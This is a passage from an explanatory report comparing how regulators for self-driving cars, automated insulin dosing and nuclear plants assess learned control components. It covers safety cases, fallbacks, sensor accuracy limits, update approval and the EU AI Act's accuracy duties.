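The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, and ordinary crash statistics don't separate out the careful drivers. Comparing two crash rates is therefore not enough. The rules require several kinds of evidence:

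- The manufacturer runs an audited safety management system, which covers how it develops, releases and maintains the software.
- It submits a safety case for the driving system.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road, and shows that the simulation is credible.
- It monitors the vehicles in service and reports significant safety events.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the template. The draft requires, for example, that the system's driving not cause a collision, but it sets no limit on how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

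The fallback depends on whether a human is available. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post from a vehicle-security company, describes one class of system that may ask a person to take over and another that may not. The first must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to what the UN rules call a mitigated risk condition.

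Authorities that monitor vehicles in service can look for near misses as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which tested whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so an authority could notice a deterioration sooner by tracking them, although some will be harmless.

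### Numbers in the EU's own regulation

The EU has had binding rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, and these do contain numbers. The numbers apply to the vehicle. One of the requirements in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) concerns a vehicle that cuts in ahead. The driverless car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than:

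v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, ρ is the 0.1 seconds the car takes to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. If the car is 60 kilometres an hour faster than the other vehicle, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

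A manufacturer can work backwards from this to what the network must do. At 20 pictures a second, the car gets about 14 pictures of the other vehicle before the cut-in and two more before it must start braking. The regulation doesn't specify how many of those pictures the network must get right, because that depends on the tracker, the radar and the rest of the design.

The regulation also requires an overall risk target. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, but allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. At 25 miles an hour, the suggested rate is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with the US rate of 1.09 for human drivers. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that its system meets this target, and no manufacturer could do that much road testing before approval. The authority therefore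 has to rely mostly on the safety argument, which it checks by sampling.

The car regulator can, for instance, feed false signals into individual units to see how the vehicle responds to a fault. Simulation can't replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its safety management system.

When the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain, the car must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a crash, it may resume normal driving only after an operator or its self-checks confirm that it is in a safe state. Because self-checks alone can be enough, the rule is less strict than Koopman's proposal, made after the Cruise accident, that a remote operator should approve any movement.

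The EU has limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. It is lifting the limit first for cars that park themselves, with extra requirements in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The cars may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid colliding with anything in their path. The approval authority sets the tests' pass/fail criteria, which are easier to write for a car park than for a city.

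### Updates, and networks that do all the driving

Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must have an approved process for managing software updates. An identification number links each approved version to its approval, and must change if an update alters a function that the regulation covers. A retrained steering network could behave differently in almost every situation without formally changing any function, so whether it needs a new number depends on how the authority interprets "function".

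In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes, instead of getting a new approval for each model update. This would make updates faster, but the authority would have to rely on that system to catch a bad version.

In the same month, Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single network handles everything from the camera picture to the driving decision. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns as limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to discarded position histories because Uber's software had separate parts. With a single network, investigators would have less to examine, and engineers would have fewer places to insert deliberate errors during tests. Japan wants to settle these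 issues before proposing specific requirements.

### Self-certification in America, authorisation in Britain

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. No federal safety standard covers automated driving systems. NHTSA acts mainly once vehicles are on the road, by investigating them and seeking recalls of those with a safety defect. It therefore judges the behaviour of the whole vehicle, as it did with Waymo's cars and the school buses, and doesn't need to know the accuracy of any component. But a defect may hurt somebody before the agency learns of it. Manufacturers can also install software updates without federal approval.

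The UN template does not change this by itself. A country that finds it can't adopt the template must notify the UN in writing and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't turn the text into regulations, but that the text may still influence what regulators consider credible evidence. NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance, last issued in 2017, and may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems.

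Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally. The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, and adapting to the road and weather, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). These principles describe driving, so a manufacturer would have to translate them into requirements for its network.

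### What the industry standards add

Laws that require a safety case leave engineers to work out much of its content using voluntary standards. The established car standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but a network that misreads a sign in low sun has not malfunctioned in this sense.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers classify the situations a car may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain, and search for unknown ones by analysis and testing. The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is difficult to make because nobody can count the unknown hazards directly.

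ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with the learned component. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, then justify the data, the training, the tests and the monitoring in service. The standard has much in common with EASA's learning assurance and AMLAS. Accuracy can be part of the evidence, but engineers have to explain why the chosen measure and threshold make the vehicle safe.

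UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as principal author, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and topics that the case must address, but sets no pass mark. It also calls for indicators that show whether the claims in the case remain true. For example, a company that claims in its safety case that pedestrians almost never step out from behind parked buses in a particular district should count how often they do, and revise the case if the claim is wrong.

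### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that estimates blood sugar every few minutes, a controller that calculates the dose, and a pump that delivers it. The controlled system, or plant, is the patient, whose response to insulin varies with food, exercise and illness. The FDA has separate rules, called special controls, for each of the three parts, so that patients can combine compatible devices from different companies.

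The FDA sets separate accuracy limits for different ranges of sensor readings because the effect of an error depends on the glucose level. When the sensor reads below 70 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 millimoles per litre), at least 85% of readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the laboratory value. Between 70 and 180, at least 70% must be within 15% of it. The manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that the sensor meets each percentage. In the clinical study, the sensor must also never read above 180 when the true value is below 70. A controller that acted on such a reading might give insulin to a patient whose blood sugar was already too low.

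The rules for the controller contain no such figures. The manufacturer needs clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic conditions of use, a study of whether people can operate the system safely, and specifications for the sensors and pumps that may connect to it. It must also show that treatment remains safe if the connection is lost. When that happens, the pump typically returns to a preset rate of insulin and alerts the patient.

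A clinical trial tests the controller in a closed loop, because the controller's doses change the patient's blood sugar. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests, and developers can use it before clinical trials.

A common outcome measure is time in range, the share of the day that blood sugar spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) tested Control-IQ, a controller with a conventional predictive algorithm. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% among the 112 patients who used it and stayed at 59% among the 56 who used a sensor and a pump without automatic control. The difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day.

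Time in range, like average accuracy, can fail to reveal rare dangers. No patient in the trial had severe low blood sugar, but 112 patients over six months is only 56 patient-years. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be about one episode per 19 patient-years. The FDA can therefore require the manufacturer to keep collecting data after the product goes on sale.

The FDA has also cleared a controller that keeps adapting in service. Beta Bionics' iLet starts from the patient's weight and then adjusts its own dosing. In a 13-week trial with 326 participants, published in 2022, a measure of long-term blood sugar fell on average from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with standard care. The trial tested the adaptation process as well as the resulting doses. Aviation regulators could in principle ask for a similar trial of AI that keeps learning, but even a few failures in it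 would be unacceptable.

Accuracy matters much more when software only makes a diagnosis. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, after a study of 900 patients. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without it. Its output doesn't change the next photograph, so an open-loop test measures most of what matters, although a missed diagnosis can still harm a patient.

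### Change plans agreed in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a medical model would often need a new FDA review. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

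- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on data from a new sensor.
- A protocol for making them, including the data, the training method, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

A version that fails the agreed tests can't be released under the plan. This is a sensible compromise between freezing a model and letting it change freely, but its value depends on the tests. For software that reads retinal photographs, the manufacturer can rerun a well-protected test set. For a retrained insulin controller, recorded blood-sugar traces would be much less useful, as recorded drives are for a retrained steering network, so the plan would need closed-loop simulations and perhaps another small trial.

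The Dutch proposal for cars is closer to these plans than to the FAA's reassessment of every new version. However, it would approve an organisation's process in general, whereas the FDA approves specified changes to a particular device.

### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have long assumed that a control system may fail. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the protection system, which shuts down the reactor, to be separate enough from the control systems that adequate protection remains if one of them fails. The protection system must also move to a safe state if it loses power, and must keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the system that controls the nuclear reaction.

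Suppose a neural network controlled the flow of water to a steam generator and let the water level fall too low. Independent sensors would detect this, and simple logic would shut down the reactor. This resembles a Simplex architecture, except that the backup shuts the plant down instead of keeping it running. As in that architecture, the network's own reliability still matters, and the network must not be able to push the plant into a state that the protection system doesn't monitor.

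A nuclear reactor is still dangerous after it shuts down. Just after shutdown, the fuel produces roughly 6% as much heat as before, so a large reactor needs cooling for a long time. Any learned component in the cooling system would therefore need its own backup.

In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper recommends starting from existing nuclear engineering principles and matching the effort to the consequences of a failure and to the AI's autonomy. It sets no binding requirements and no accuracy threshold. The regulators recognise that the failure probability of an AI component is hard to estimate, so they emphasise designs that remain safe when the component fails. They also discuss data quality, human operators, and managing a model throughout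 its life.

A month later the NRC published an assessment by the Southwest Research Institute of where NRC guidance might not fit AI. The problem areas included guides that assume a person carries out an action, and guidance on software for critical applications. The assessment was for the NRC to consider and did not create new rules.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation already expects two kinds of evidence for computer-based safety systems: evidence from the developer that it built the system well, and independent examination and tests that provide separate confidence in the finished product. This is close to a compromise in the aviation debate over whether to test a system's behaviour or examine its development. A neural network makes both kinds of evidence harder to produce, which is a good reason to keep it out of the protection system.

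American nuclear operators may change a plant without prior approval from the NRC if the change meets a set of criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or make a new type of accident possible. An operator could probably meet these criteria for software that searches maintenance records. The operator would struggle to rule out a new type of accident with a retrained controller whose failures nobody can list in advance, so it would probably need the NRC's approval.

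### The EU AI Act's demand for accuracy

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and regulates accuracy directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components of products and of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the measures used to calculate it, in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum figure. For robustness, the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and it requires providers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

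These duties apply more directly to some products than to others. The Act largely exempted cars and aircraft from the start, leaving them to their own sector laws but requiring the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The June 2026 amendments treat machinery similarly. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Act no longer applies directly to products under the machinery regulation, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements to that regulation.

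For medical devices, lifts, toys and watercraft, the amendments let the Commission limit how far the Act applies where the sector's own law has similar requirements for AI. Until it does, the manufacturer of a learned insulin controller would have to satisfy both laws. EU law puts closed-loop dosing systems in the highest class of medical devices, so an outside body has to assess them. That requirement also makes an AI safety component in such a system high-risk under the Act. A safety component in a nuclear plant may fall under the heading of critical infrastructure.

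A declared accuracy figure helps a hospital or factory choose between products and gives an authority something to check. It could also mislead a buyer who takes 99% accuracy to mean the machine is 99% safe. The manufacturer could reduce that risk by stating the test conditions and the largest errors.

### Where the sectors agree and differ

| | Cars | Insulin dosing in the United States | Nuclear plants |
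|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority approves | A driving system in a type of vehicle, in the EU; nothing in advance at federal level in the United States | The sensor, the controller and the pump | The plant, and significant changes to it |
| Main evidence | Safety case, audits and tests of the vehicle | Clinical results, user studies and engineering tests | Safety analysis of the plant and evidence about its safety systems |
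| Required score for the model | None | None for the controller; accuracy limits for the sensor | None |
| Fallback | A safe stop, or a human who takes over | A preset dose and an alert | An independent system that shuts down the reactor |
| Updates | An approved update process in the EU; no federal approval in the United States | A new review, or a plan agreed in advance | The operator checks the change and asks the regulator if it fails the criteria |

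Regulators in all three sectors look beyond accuracy when a component controls something, but for different reasons. Nuclear regulators can give a controller's accuracy less weight because an independent system limits the harm it can do. The FDA can measure the benefit to patients directly, since a trial of a few hundred people can show a good deal about average blood sugar. Car regulators have neither advantage, because a car can't always stop safely and deaths are too rare to measure before approval. European authorities therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's argument and on monitoring after approval. In the United States, NHTSA looks beyond accuracy only in that it judges what vehicles do on the road.

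The FDA's rules for blood-sugar sensors are the clearest exception, and a reasonable one. A sensor's readings can be compared with a true value, the FDA knows which errors are dangerous, and many different controllers may use the same sensor. Car regulators could set similar limits for a component whose job is equally well defined, such as measuring the distance to the vehicle ahead. This would be harder for an end-to-end network, which has no separate distance estimate to test.
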